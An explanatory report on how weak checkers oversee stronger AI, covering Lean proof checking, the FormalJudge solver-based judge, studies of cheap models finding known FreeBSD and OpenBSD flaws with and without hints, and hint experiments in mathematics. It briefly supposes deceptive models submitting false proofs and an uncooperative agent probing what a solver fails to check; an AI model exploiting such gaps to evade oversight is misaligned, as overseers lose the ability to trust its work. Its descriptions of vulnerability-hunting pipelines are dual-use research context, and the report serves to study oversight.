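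Statements about infinitely many numbers work in a similar way, except that the evidence is a procedure. A proof that every multiple of 4 is even takes any number of the form 4k and returns 2k as the number to double. The kernel checks once, with k left as a symbol, that 4k equals 2 × 2k, instead of trying k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Longer proofs are chains of such steps. If an earlier theorem has the form "if A, then B", a proof can use it to establish B by supplying evidence for A. The kernel compares that evidence with what the theorem requires and rejects the proof if they don't match. It doesn't need to find the steps, judge whether they are plausible or understand their purpose, so a simple program can check a proof however hard it was to find.

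The kernel and a weak language model are both weak checkers, but the model's occasional mistakes add up over a long proof, while a correctly written kernel only takes longer to check it. Even if a deceptive model submits many clever false proofs, none will pass unless the kernel has a bug. People can guard against bugs by running the same proof through several independently written checkers.

A careful user also has to check whether a Lean proof relies on axioms its author added or on "sorry", a placeholder for a proof nobody has written yet. A proof that relies on either may compile without establishing the theorem. One command lists every axiom a proof uses, including the one behind "sorry".

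Failing to formalise a proof can be informative too. In August 2026, Daniel Simon published a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which would have threatened lattice-based cryptography if it worked. Saarinen could formalise the algorithm but not the proof that it works, because at least two of the lemmas looked wrong. Three other researchers then showed that the algorithm doesn't solve the problem.

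### A proof that needed experts

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give n − 1 pairs, a square grid gives about 2n, and a carefully scaled grid gives slightly more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero.

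This is also a counterexample, but nobody can check it by counting. The conjecture concerns what happens as n grows without limit, so no single arrangement refutes it. The disproof needs an infinite family of arrangements and an argument that the whole family has enough pairs. That argument uses advanced algebraic number theory, so the result isn't quick to verify even though it is a disproof.

OpenAI therefore turned to outside mathematicians. Nine of them wrote a shorter, human-verified version of the proof, which appears with their comments in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues. Daniel Litt recalls being asked to help because of familiarity with one of the main techniques, and being convinced quickly. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, reports in the same paper lacking the background in algebraic number theory to assess the disproof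 in detail. So the proof did not receive nine independent checks, and knowing the relevant mathematics mattered more for checking it than general ability. Gowers also guesses that a fairly short series of hints, beginning with "Look for a counterexample", could have guided an expert to the proof.

The experts improved the argument, which a kernel can't do. The model's proof used many primes at one step, and Will Sawin noticed that a single prime was enough. The original proof also gave no value for δ, and Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014.

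### What a formal check leaves open

A kernel establishes that a proof matches its formal statement, but that statement may differ from what people meant. Suppose someone formalises Fermat's Last Theorem as "no whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2", and forgets to require that the numbers be positive. This version is false because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, so a model could "disprove" the theorem in one line.

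A statement can also be true for an uninteresting reason. Lean would accept a proof that every prime between 90 and 96 is divisible by 7, because there are no primes in that range. The same thing happens less obviously when the assumptions of a long theorem contradict one another, since anything follows from a contradiction.

Many of the risks lie in definitions. Saarinen shows the formal statement of an OpenAI theorem about how hard it is to estimate the distance from a given point to the nearest point of a lattice. The statement is only a few lines long because most of its meaning is in two definitions, "NPHardPromise" and "integerTargetGapPromiseAt". To know what Lean has certified, a reader has to look up both, then the definitions they depend on. If "NPHardPromise" accidentally applied to every problem, the proof would be valid but would not show that estimating the distance is hard.

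Green warns that checking whether a formal statement is the right one often takes human experts. This is still a much smaller job than checking the proof, which may be hundreds of times longer. People can also test a definition much as they would a program. A definition of "prime", for example, should accept 83 and reject 8051.

Checking that a formal statement matches the intended claim is easiest for famous problems. Experts have known the local smoothing conjecture since 1991, so they can compare the formal version with the published one. If a model proposes both a new theorem and the concepts in it, there is no published version to compare. The formal statement may also cover only part of the claim. In the AES work, a Lean theorem confirms the identity behind the new fingerprint, but *An improved attack on 7-round AES* points out that it doesn't prove that the complete attack works.

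The gap between what a machine can check and what an overseer needs to know is widest when there is no agreed formal statement of the claim. Lean can check a proof that a program never writes outside its own memory, but it can't check that a research plan is safe until somebody defines "safe" precisely. A mistake in that definition would carry over into every proof based on it.

### Who understands the result

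A correct proof of the right statement may still leave people with little understanding. Saarinen recalls a 2021 exchange about the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project led by the mathematician Johan Commelin that used Lean to check a difficult theorem by Peter Scholze. When asked who understood the proof apart from its authors, Scholze replied, "I guess the computer does, as does Johan Commelin."

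Understanding a proof matters because people want to use its ideas elsewhere. Thomas Bloom, another of the nine mathematicians, asks of any AI proof whether it has taught us something new about the problem. In Alon and colleagues, Bloom answers with a moderate yes for the unit distance disproof. Bloom thinks it suggests that number theory has much more to offer geometry than people had thought, but that it lacks the powerful new geometric tools a proof of the conjecture would probably have introduced.

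Computer scientists have started to change their rules in response. The program committee of STOC 2027, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under its experimental rules, each author can submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Each paper needs a video of an author explaining it. Authors and reviewers may use AI. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 for earlier editions.

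These rules mostly test understanding and accountability. A video may expose an author who can't explain the main idea, but an author can also explain a false proof fluently or rehearse a script that a model wrote. Saarinen predicts that, at least in cryptography, conferences that already ask for working code will also require machine-checkable proofs when a proof is a paper's main contribution. Some cryptography papers already have 50 pages of proofs in appendices that reviewers don't have to read. Requiring both a formal proof and an explanation would make sense, since neither can replace the other.

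### Leaving the logic to a solver

Most of what AI agents do involves no theorem, but part of judging it may still be formal. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) splits the job between a language model, which picks out facts, and a solver, which does the logic.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800. If the agent books a flight, the hotel stay must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay from 15 March. A model breaks the request into small questions, such as what the trip cost and when the flight lands. Software reads the answers from the agent's records where it can, and the model answers the rest. The system then writes the rules in Dafny, a language for proving properties of programs, and a solver called Z3 checks them. The $750 total is within the budget, but the hotel stay starts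 a day too early, so the booking fails.

The researchers compared this method with asking a model for a verdict and with letting the model write Python scripts to help it decide. The table shows average accuracy across seven agents, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge.

| Type of test | Verdict from the model | Model with Python scripts | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour when using tools | 60% | 66% | 76% |
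| Following the user's constraints | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Agents that invent results | 65% | 75% | 94% |

Another experiment tested weak judges on strong agents, using Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters in both roles. Each judge assessed 200 deceptive and 200 honest runs for each size of agent. Judges using baseline methods, such as giving a direct verdict, were right 78% to 85% of the time about the smallest agent but only 62% to 71% about the largest. With FormalJudge, accuracy stayed between 91% and 96%, and even the smallest judge was right more than 90% of the time about the largest agent.

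These figures measure agreement with other models, because the "correct" verdicts came from a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. If that panel missed a deception, a judge that caught it would be marked wrong. The results therefore show that a small model can reproduce a strong panel's verdicts much more cheaply, but they don't show that it can catch deceptions the panel would miss.

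Formal proof also probably doesn't account for the whole improvement. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues argue that Python scripts check only particular cases, whereas Dafny proofs cover all of them. But a finished booking is one particular case, so a correct Python script would also find that 750 is less than 800. Much of the gain may come from asking the model small factual questions instead of one large one.

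The researchers attribute most of the remaining errors to the two steps that the language model still does: turning the request into rules and reading facts from the record. The first step goes wrong in their own Paris example, where the user wanted the hotel to start on the day of arrival but the formal rule also allows a later start. An agent could book a hotel from 20 March, leave the traveller without a room for four nights and still pass the check.

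Mistakes like this matter more when the agent can see the rules. In another test, agents received the rules they had broken and tried again. Over three rounds, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.7% to 99.8%, and the smallest Qwen model's rose from 30.8% to 49.4%. An uncooperative agent could use the same feedback to find out what the solver doesn't check.

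## Hint experiments in software security

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected partners because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Within ten days, the security companies AISLE and Semgrep had tested whether cheaper models could find the same flaws when told where to look. The tests differed mainly in how much guidance the models received, so together they resemble one experiment run at several hint levels. Both companies sell products that find flaws in code. AISLE benefits if customers believe that a good system can make up for a cheap model, and Semgrep benefits if they believe that models work best alongside conventional scanning tools.

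Most of the tests used two flaws that Anthropic had publicised. One had been in FreeBSD, an operating system, for 17 years and could give an attacker full control of a machine. It is a common kind of mistake in a single function. The other had been in OpenBSD, a related system, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine. It is much subtler because its three parts do harm only in combination.

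The table shows how models other than Mythos Preview did with different amounts of help. The rows also differ in models, prompts and scoring, so only large differences in results are informative.

| What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 files, one at a time | Missing from both final lists | Not tested |
| The right file and a simple request | Main finding in 2 of 40 runs | Main finding in 1 of 40 runs |
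| The right file, in a scanner with several stages | Flagged in 13 of 18 runs | No result reported |
| The right function and a simple request | Identified in 35 of 40 runs | At least two of the three parts in 29 of 40 runs |
| The right function, with context or a leading question | Flagged by 8 of 8 models | Fully explained by 1 of 8 models |

### How Mythos Preview searched

Anthropic also narrowed the search before its model started looking for flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes giving each copy of the model a program's source code, a short request to find a vulnerability, and one file to focus on. The model had rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting flaws, and the researchers started with the highest-rated files. Each copy could test suspected flaws by running the program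 with a tool that detects memory errors. Another copy then read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and important.

A copy of Mythos Preview may also have started from the right file, but nobody knew in advance which file that was. About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure only makes sense with hindsight. If one run on the right file were always enough, naming the file in advance would have saved up to about $20,000. The hint was probably worth less than that, because the other runs produced several dozen more findings.

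### The right function, with extra help

In AISLE's first test, Fort gave eight small or cheap models the faulty FreeBSD function, with a note explaining what it does and which value comes from the network. Each model answered once, without tools. All eight flagged the flaw, including GPT-OSS-20b, an open model that uses 3.6 billion parameters per token and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

The OpenBSD test gave the models more help. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that the prompt told them to consider what certain comparisons do when numbers "wrap around", as a car's odometer does after its highest reading. Wraparound is one of the three parts of the flaw, so the prompt contained an idea hint as well as a location hint. Even so, only GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole flaw, and it also proposed essentially the same fix that OpenBSD had adopted. Kimi K2 explained much of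 the flaw. Qwen3 32B declared the OpenBSD code robust, although it had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly.

Fort calls these results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an unguided scan. The results show that several cheap models can recognise a simple flaw in a function that someone has picked out for them, and that one of these models can recognise a subtle flaw if it also gets a hint.

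### The test on repaired code

After Fort published these results, a reader gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times on each version. Only GPT-OSS-120b cleared the repaired function every time. Qwen3 32B cleared it twice and Codestral once. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 flagged it in all three runs.

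This is the most important result in the dispute for anyone who wants to use weak models as checkers. Three of the six models gave the same verdict on both versions in every run, so an overseer would have learned nothing by asking them. Across all six models, a flag multiplies the odds that the function is faulty by only 1.5. The original test, with its result of eight out of eight, couldn't reveal this problem because it didn't include any sound code.

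A verdict of "safe" was more informative, since no model called the faulty FreeBSD function safe. But this doesn't hold for subtler flaws, because Qwen3 32B called the flawed OpenBSD code safe.

Showing a model a single function makes the function's flaws easier to notice, but it may also have caused some of the false alarms by leaving out information that would show the function is safe. The models' most common argument was that a certain length could be negative and so pass the new check. A definition elsewhere in FreeBSD's code rules this out, but models that see only one function can't look it up. Fort notes that the check would work even if the length could be negative, so a careful model could still have judged the function safe.

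GPT-OSS-120b's perfect score could also be luck. If each of the six models had a 50% chance of flagging the repaired function on each run, there would be a 55% chance that at least one of them cleared it three times in a row. GPT-OSS-120b also cleared the repaired code in three more runs of a later AISLE test, which makes luck less likely.

A model that checks one repaired function correctly can still fail on other code. Fort also tested more than 25 models on a short Java program that looks as if it has a well-known kind of flaw but is harmless. GPT-OSS-20b correctly cleared the program, while GPT-OSS-120b raised a false alarm, even though GPT-OSS-120b had done better on the repaired function.

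### The right file or the right function

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) removed the leading question and tested two levels of location hint. It asked five models, three of them leading commercial ones, to find the vulnerability in either the whole file or just the faulty function. Each model had eight runs per condition.

The table gives the number of successful runs out of eight. For whole files, a run succeeded if its main finding was the right function. Brackets show further runs that mentioned the function only as a secondary or corrected finding. For single functions, a run succeeded if it explained at least two of the three parts of the OpenBSD flaw, or part of the mechanism of the FreeBSD flaw.

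| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 (7) | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 (2) | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 (1) | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1 (7) | 8 | 0 (1) | 6 |

Models given the whole file made the right function their main finding in only 3 of 80 runs. Most of them explained much of either flaw when given only the function. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged the FreeBSD function in all eight runs but never explained how the flaw worked.

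Semgrep's summary makes the models look weaker than its tables do. Semgrep reports that no model found the flaws "without extremely revealing hints", but most of the models made substantial progress when given just the right function. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* goes further and describes the models as mostly failing even when given the function. For DeepSeek R1 on the FreeBSD function, Semgrep's text lists five misses and three empty replies, which is the model's score on the whole file. The run-by-run results show that the model identified the flaw four times, reported something else once and gave three empty replies. Some of Semgrep's totals also differ from its run-by-run results, so the figures here come from the individual runs.

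However, the scores for single functions probably overstate the models' ability. Semgrep reports no runs on repaired functions, and some of these models might have reported similar problems in safe code. The OpenBSD scoring seems to have been based on keywords, since one of DeepSeek R1's runs got full marks even though it concluded that the code was safe.

The OpenBSD results also show that the wraparound was the hardest part of the flaw to think of. Models noticed it in only 4 of 40 runs, but noticed each of the other two parts in at least 29. AISLE's prompt had pointed to the wraparound. With that clue, two of AISLE's eight models worked out how it mattered, and DeepSeek R1 considered it and dismissed it. The two tests used different models, so comparing them can't show how much the clue helped, but the results suggest that a hint is of little use to a model that can't follow it up.

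The location hint is much easier to replace, since a simple program can show a model every function in turn. Semgrep recommends a similar approach, in which conventional software picks out suspicious places for a model to examine.

### Scanning the whole kernel

AISLE's answer to critics who said that it had given the models too much help was to scan everything. AISLE built a scanner called nano-analyzer, which processes each file in three stages:

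1. A cheap model writes a briefing on the file, covering what it does and where untrusted data enters.
2. The model looks for flaws with the help of this briefing and a prompt that describes common types of flaw.
3. The model reviews each suspected flaw several times and can search the rest of the code for evidence. A final call to a model settles whether to keep it.

The scanner never runs the code it examines. Its default model was GPT-5.4-nano, then the cheapest in OpenAI's range.

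AISLE first ran six models on the file that contained the FreeBSD flaw, three times each on the version before the repair and three times each on the version after. The models reported the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the faulty file and in 1 of 18 on the repaired one. Three of the models were also in the earlier test of isolated functions, which allows a rough comparison between the two tests.

| GPT-OSS-20b, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3 32B | Function alone | Whole file in the scanner |
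|---|---|---|
| Flagged the faulty code | 9 of 9 runs | 6 of 9 runs |
| Flagged the repaired code | 4 of 9 runs | 1 of 9 runs |

The scanner seems to have made the models better at telling the two versions apart, though they missed the real flaw more often. It also did far better on the whole file than Semgrep's simple request, even though Semgrep used stronger models. This is good evidence for AISLE's view that the system around a model matters. But the replay counted only alarms about this flaw, so a model could have raised several false alarms about other parts of the repaired file and still received a perfect score.

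AISLE also tried the scanner on flaws it had previously found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It reports results for only one of them, which it chose because the models detected it most reliably, and acknowledges that some of the others weren't detected by any model. It doesn't report testing the scanner on the OpenBSD flaw.

AISLE then scanned about 35,000 files from the kernel, or core, of the FreeBSD operating system in ten hours. All the work, including a scan of the OpenBSD kernel and the replays, cost less than $100 in model use. That is less than a third of a cent per FreeBSD file, so a location hint would have saved very little money on reading files.

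Reviewing the results took more effort, because hundreds of suspected flaws survived the scanner's third stage. AISLE ranked them by the scanner's confidence, closely reviewed the top 30 to 40 with help from AI coding assistants, and found that several were real. One was in the same subsystem as the Mythos flaw, and FreeBSD's maintainer for that subsystem confirmed it. The FreeBSD security team began investigating another that was about 26 years old. So a very cheap model can find flaws that earlier reviewers missed, without a location hint.

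A full scan can find some real flaws and still miss a particular one. AISLE argues that scanning any folder that contains the faulty file would give the same result as the replay, since the scanner treats each file separately. This is right about the scanner, but in a full scan the alarm about the Mythos flaw would have been one of hundreds, and a reviewer would have seen it only if it ranked near the top. If 400 alarms had survived and the ranking were no better than chance, a real flaw among them would have had at most a one in ten chance of a close review. The scanner's confidence ranking may do much better than chance, but the replay didn't test it.

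The replay also benefited from hindsight, because AISLE knew which file to test and what a correct answer looked like. AISLE notes elsewhere that FreeBSD had published its advisory about the flaw on 26 March, before Anthropic's announcement.

### An independent rerun

In *System Over Model, Tested*, the blogger clearbluejar describes running AISLE's scanner on a more realistic target, the roughly 50 files of the subsystem that contained the FreeBSD flaw. Both models were open and small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

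| | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws before review | 157 | 173 |
| Suspected flaws that survived | 30 | 21 |
| Was the Mythos flaw among them? | No | No |

Gemma missed the flaw because it relied on a safety check that wasn't in the code. GPT-OSS-20b identified the flaw, but two of its three reviews were uncertain, so the scanner dropped it.

Both models usually did better when clearbluejar reran the stage that had failed. Gemma caught the flaw in all 17 further scans of the file, and GPT-OSS-20b kept it in 11 of 14 further reviews. At those rates, the chance that both models would miss it in the original runs was less than 2%. Either the original misses were bad luck or the reruns were easier. Either way, one run per model was too few to judge them, and three runs, as in AISLE's tests, aren't many more.

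Rerunning the scanner doesn't remove the false alarms. When clearbluejar checked Gemma's 30 surviving findings against the code, only one was a real defect, and it was unrelated to the Mythos flaw. If the scanner had also kept the Mythos flaw, the list would have had 31 findings, two of them real defects.

At Gemma's rate of 30 alarms in about 50 files, scanning the whole kernel would produce around 21,000 alarms, whereas AISLE ended up with hundreds. Code that handles network data may trigger more alarms than the rest of the kernel, or GPT-5.4-nano may flag code less readily than Gemma. Either way, someone using a different cheap model might not get a list as manageable as AISLE's.

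Adding a stage in which the same model checked whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw reduced the false alarms. It cut Gemma's list from 30 to 5 and GPT-OSS-20b's from 21 to 4. The Mythos flaw wasn't in the original lists, so clearbluejar tested it separately, and the new stage kept it in all five runs. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the complete system would have found the flaw in one pass. The five flaws left on Gemma's list also seem to have been false alarms, which suggests that the new stage removed the one real defect. All these experiments cost about $12. They also serve as advertising for a training course that clearbluejar sells on the same methods.

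### Benchmarks with several hint levels

Two flaws can't show how much hints help in general. Some benchmarks test models on many flaws and control how much information each model gets. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, collected 1,507 past flaws from 188 software projects. A model has to produce an input that crashes the faulty version of a program but not the repaired one, so no human or AI judge has to decide whether it succeeded. The benchmark has four levels:

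| Level | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The faulty program's code |
| 1 | The code and a short description of the flaw |
| 2 | Also a record of where the program crashed |
| 3 | Also the repair |

GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws from the code alone and about 9.4% when it also had a description, which had a median length of only 24 words. It did considerably better still with the crash record or the repair. The score from code alone somewhat understates the model's ability to find flaws, because finding a different flaw usually didn't count.

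Scores at the level with a description have risen sharply since the 2025 paper, where the best was 22%. By June 2026, Mythos Preview had reached 83.1%, GPT-5.5 81.8%, and the best open model, GLM-5.1, 68.7%, according to LLM Stats, a website that collects developers' own figures. Within a year, an open model could usually succeed with a description that had been too little for most models in 2025, at least at causing a crash.

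Even models that fit on one graphics card can now use such descriptions. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, tested 12 versions of the open Qwen models on ten CyberGym tasks, with three runs per task. Each version succeeded in 12 to 21 of its 30 runs. These counts slightly overstate the models' ability, because nearly any input would have solved two of the tasks. On the four hardest tasks, the Qwen 3.5 models succeeded in 7 of 96 runs, and the newer Qwen 3.8 models in 12 of 24.

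In almost every run that García-Carrasco and colleagues examined, including the failures, the model named the faulty function and correctly stated what was wrong with it, but it often couldn't build an input that triggered the flaw. In one run, the model made 243 attempts, all with the same formatting mistake. CyberGym's descriptions usually give the flaw's approximate location and cause, so the models understood the hint but might not have found the flaw without it.

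CyberGym's descriptions mix location hints with idea hints. In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) isolated one kind of idea hint. They gave eight AI agents up to three attempts at each of 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. At the lowest of four hint levels, an agent got no information about the flaw. The second level gave the flaw's general type, such as a missing check on who may delete a project. The third added the title of the original report, and the fourth gave the full report.

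The agents found between 0% and 12.5% of the flaws without a hint, and produced working demonstrations for between 32.5% and 67.5% when given the full report. Knowing only the type of flaw nearly doubled the total rewards the agents would have earned, from $9,700 to $18,705, but rewards vary so much from flaw to flaw that this doesn't mean they found twice as many.

The type of flaw is an idea hint, and a searcher who lacks it can try each type on a list instead. The standard catalogue has fewer than 1,000 types, and the 40 flaws in BountyBench belong to only 27. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents could use more computing power to go through the types, though they didn't test what happens when an agent is given the wrong type. A model told to look for a certain flaw may be more likely to report one that isn't there, so the search would probably produce many more false alarms. The agents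 in these tests are from 2025, and the CyberGym scores suggest that newer ones would do much better.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026) separates the two kinds of hint more cleanly. In its tests on websites, the agent first gets only the site's address, then also learns which pages are vulnerable, and finally learns what type of flaw each page has. Comparing scores between these levels could show how much each kind of hint helps a given model.

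### What each side concludes

AISLE concludes that the decisive advantage in AI security "is the system, not the model". It argues that a cheap model that reads everything can make up for its weaker judgement, so defenders needn't wait for access to Mythos Preview. Fort adds in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE and Anthropic each received credit for three FreeBSD flaws in the same release cycle. But this compares the two companies' whole efforts, and AISLE's main product is far more elaborate than nano-analyzer. The company has also used a range of models, including Anthropic's.

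Semgrep replies that discovery is "orders of magnitude harder than verification". In its view, finding a known flaw again shows little unless we know how many false alarms came with it. A LessWrong commenter, in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, compares AISLE's first test to "distinguishing a needle from a single straw" and says the hard part is finding the needle in a haystack.

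AISLE's kernel scan partly answers this objection, since nobody told the model where to look. But it doesn't answer the point about false alarms, and it concerns simpler flaws than the one in OpenBSD. Some public accounts of the dispute ignored these limits. The Decoder reported AISLE's first test under the headline *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. Fort's caveats don't support that headline, since he accepts that Mythos Preview is very capable. The security expert Schneier (2026) similarly described a smaller, cheaper model as "just as good" in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, though it needed more help from the user.

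Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages in this area are probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. Reports of newly found flaws rose sharply after its release, but Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in credits, so more searching could explain much of the rise.

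Results from individual projects also don't show what a cheaper model would have found in the same code with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked tool for transferring data that other AI tools had already searched thoroughly. In Firefox, it accounted for 271 of the 423 security fixes in April 2026.

Automatic testing may explain part of Mythos Preview's advantage. Carlini and colleagues could discard imaginary memory errors because their model ran each program and tried to make it crash. They report that they had done a similar search with the older Opus 4.6, and that all 112 flaws they sent to Firefox's developers were real. Nano-analyzer doesn't run any code, so people have to separate the real flaws from the false alarms. If small open models keep getting better at triggering flaws, as the Qwen results suggest, someone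 could combine them with a cheap scanner and discard most of the false alarms automatically.

Anthropic replies in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) that its main concern was Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, not its ability to find them. On ExploitBench, a test based on 41 repaired flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, every model tested could trigger the flaws when it had the repair as a guide. Mythos Preview also built complete attacks for 21 of them, while no other model built any in the standard set-up.

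That advantage didn't last long. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May 2026 that models at Mythos Preview's level would be widely available within six to twelve months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement has since reported a score of 100% on the same benchmark.

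## Hint experiments in mathematics and question answering

Most hints in the software tests pointed to a place in the code, such as a file or function. Mathematics problems seldom have an equivalent, so a hint usually has to supply an idea. Researchers have measured how much such hints help and tested how models respond to false ones. The tests with false hints matter for oversight because a weak checker may have to judge a false claim.

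### Hints that outline a solution

In *HintMR*, Hossain, Zhou and colleagues (2026) paired a small model that solves contest mathematics problems (the solver) with a second model (the hinter). The hinter writes an ordered list of hints, each about the next step, without giving the final answer. The solver starts from the problem and the first hint, revises its working with each further hint, and answers after the last one.

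The researchers compared several hinters. One was GPT-5.2, which saw a reference solution while writing its hints. People then checked and corrected those hints. Another was a small model that the researchers trained on GPT-5.2's hints for 101 other problems. It wrote its hints without seeing a solution. The table shows how many problems one solver, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, got right.

| Help for the solver | Olympiad problems (75) | MATH-500 sample (74) | AIME 2024 (29) |
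|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 48 | 6 |
| None, but a majority vote over eight attempts | 36 | 52 | 6 |
| Hints from an untrained small model | 32 | 51 | 8 |
| Hints from the trained small model | 45 | 63 | 10 |
| Hints from GPT-5.2 | 52 | 61 | 20 |

The largest gain was on AIME 2024, an American school contest, where GPT-5.2's hints raised the score from 6 to 20. Taking a majority vote over eight attempts without hints produced about ten times as much text and did not improve the score. Some of those attempts may still have been right, because a majority vote helps only if the right answer is the most common one.

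A short leak would probably produce smaller gains than these. The AIME problems had 12 hints each on average, so the solver was following an outline of the solution rather than a single clue.

More surprisingly, the trained small hinter solved only 29 of the 75 olympiad problems by itself, fewer than the solver's 33, yet its hints raised the solver's score to 45. A model can therefore give useful hints on problems that it can't reliably solve, at least after learning from a stronger model's hints. Working in steps doesn't explain the gain, because the untrained hinter used the same procedure and didn't help on those problems. Its hints even lowered the olympiad score of another solver, based on Llama, from 32 to 20, evidently because that solver couldn't identify which hints to ignore.

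### Taking hints away

*PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models by removing hints instead of adding them. Its puzzles come from Puzzling Stack Exchange, where people post riddles, ciphers and logic problems that they already know the answers to. About a fifth of the puzzles include hints from the person who posted them. The researchers ran two models on 40 of these puzzles, with and without the hints. GPT-6.1 Sol's runs had errors on two puzzles, which left 38.

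| Model | Hints per puzzle | Puzzles | Solved with hints | Solved without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | One | 21 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Two or more | 17 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | One | 21 | 11 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Two or more | 19 | 9 | 4 |

Without the hints, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 10.5 percentage points lower and Opus 5.5 scored 15.0 points lower. Nearly all of the drop was on puzzles with two or more hints. One explanation is that a single hint is often too vague to help. Another is that authors add more hints when nobody can solve a puzzle, so the puzzles with several hints may be the ones that most need them.

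The sample is small, and models don't always give the same answer twice. Sharma and colleagues also twice ran the puzzles that had no hints, with identical prompts. Between runs, 9 to 13 puzzles changed in each direction, so the changes mostly cancelled out and accuracy moved by at most 1.4 points. At that rate, about four of 40 puzzles would change by chance, and a net loss or gain of two would be normal. GPT-6.1 Sol's net loss of four is therefore only suggestive, while Opus 5.5's loss of six is stronger evidence.

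### When the idea isn't the missing part

An idea hint is useful only to a model that can carry out the idea. In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) tested this with university-level theorems that models had to prove in Lean. For most problems, experts had written a multiple-choice question about which theorem or strategy would be most useful. One problem is to find the average time a random walk takes to reach either of two boundaries, and the correct choice is the "optional stopping theorem". The researchers turned these questions and their correct answers into hints.

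The hints improved the Lean proofs of two general-purpose models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1, but substantially reduced the scores of two versions of Goedel-Prover, a model specialised in writing Lean proofs. Yuan and colleagues suggest that hints in ordinary language interfere with the formal proof patterns that specialised provers have learned.

A simpler reason may be that the specialised provers did not understand the hints. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the right strategy only 20% and 21% of the time, about what guessing among five options would achieve. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose it 75% of the time but, without hints, proved only 5% of the theorems. For that model, writing a proof that Lean would accept was much harder than choosing a suitable method.

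Tools can remove that obstacle. As an agent that could search Lean's library and read its error messages, GPT-5.4 proved 21 theorems it had failed to prove without these tools. Most of the agents' proofs were short, and the agents did worse on problems that needed a new argument with many steps. How much a leaked idea helps a weak model therefore depends on the tools its user has.

### Trusting a dog

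All of these hints were meant to help, but in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) studied hints that might be wrong. They gave three small models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions followed by a sentence such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)." Other versions attributed the hint to a friend or a professor. The researchers chose option X regardless of whether it was correct, and ran each question hundreds of times to measure how the hint changed the model's answers.

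They measured the change in *log-odds*. If a model picks an option with probability p, the option's log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). This measure is convenient because the average shift was roughly the same whether the model had picked the option 10% or 90% of the time without a hint. The table gives average shifts for two of the models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, and shows how each shift would change the probability of an option that the model otherwise picks 25% of the time.

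| Hint | Shift in log-odds | 25% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| A dog thinks the answer is X | +2 or more | 71% or more |
| A malicious actor trying to mislead you thinks the answer is X | about +0.44 | 34% |
| A professor thinks the answer is not X | −3.1 (Qwen), −1.5 (Gemma) | 1% (Qwen), 7% (Gemma) |

The professor's positive hints had more influence than the dog's, but the friend and the dog had nearly the same effect. Even a source the prompt described as malicious made models slightly more likely to choose its answer.

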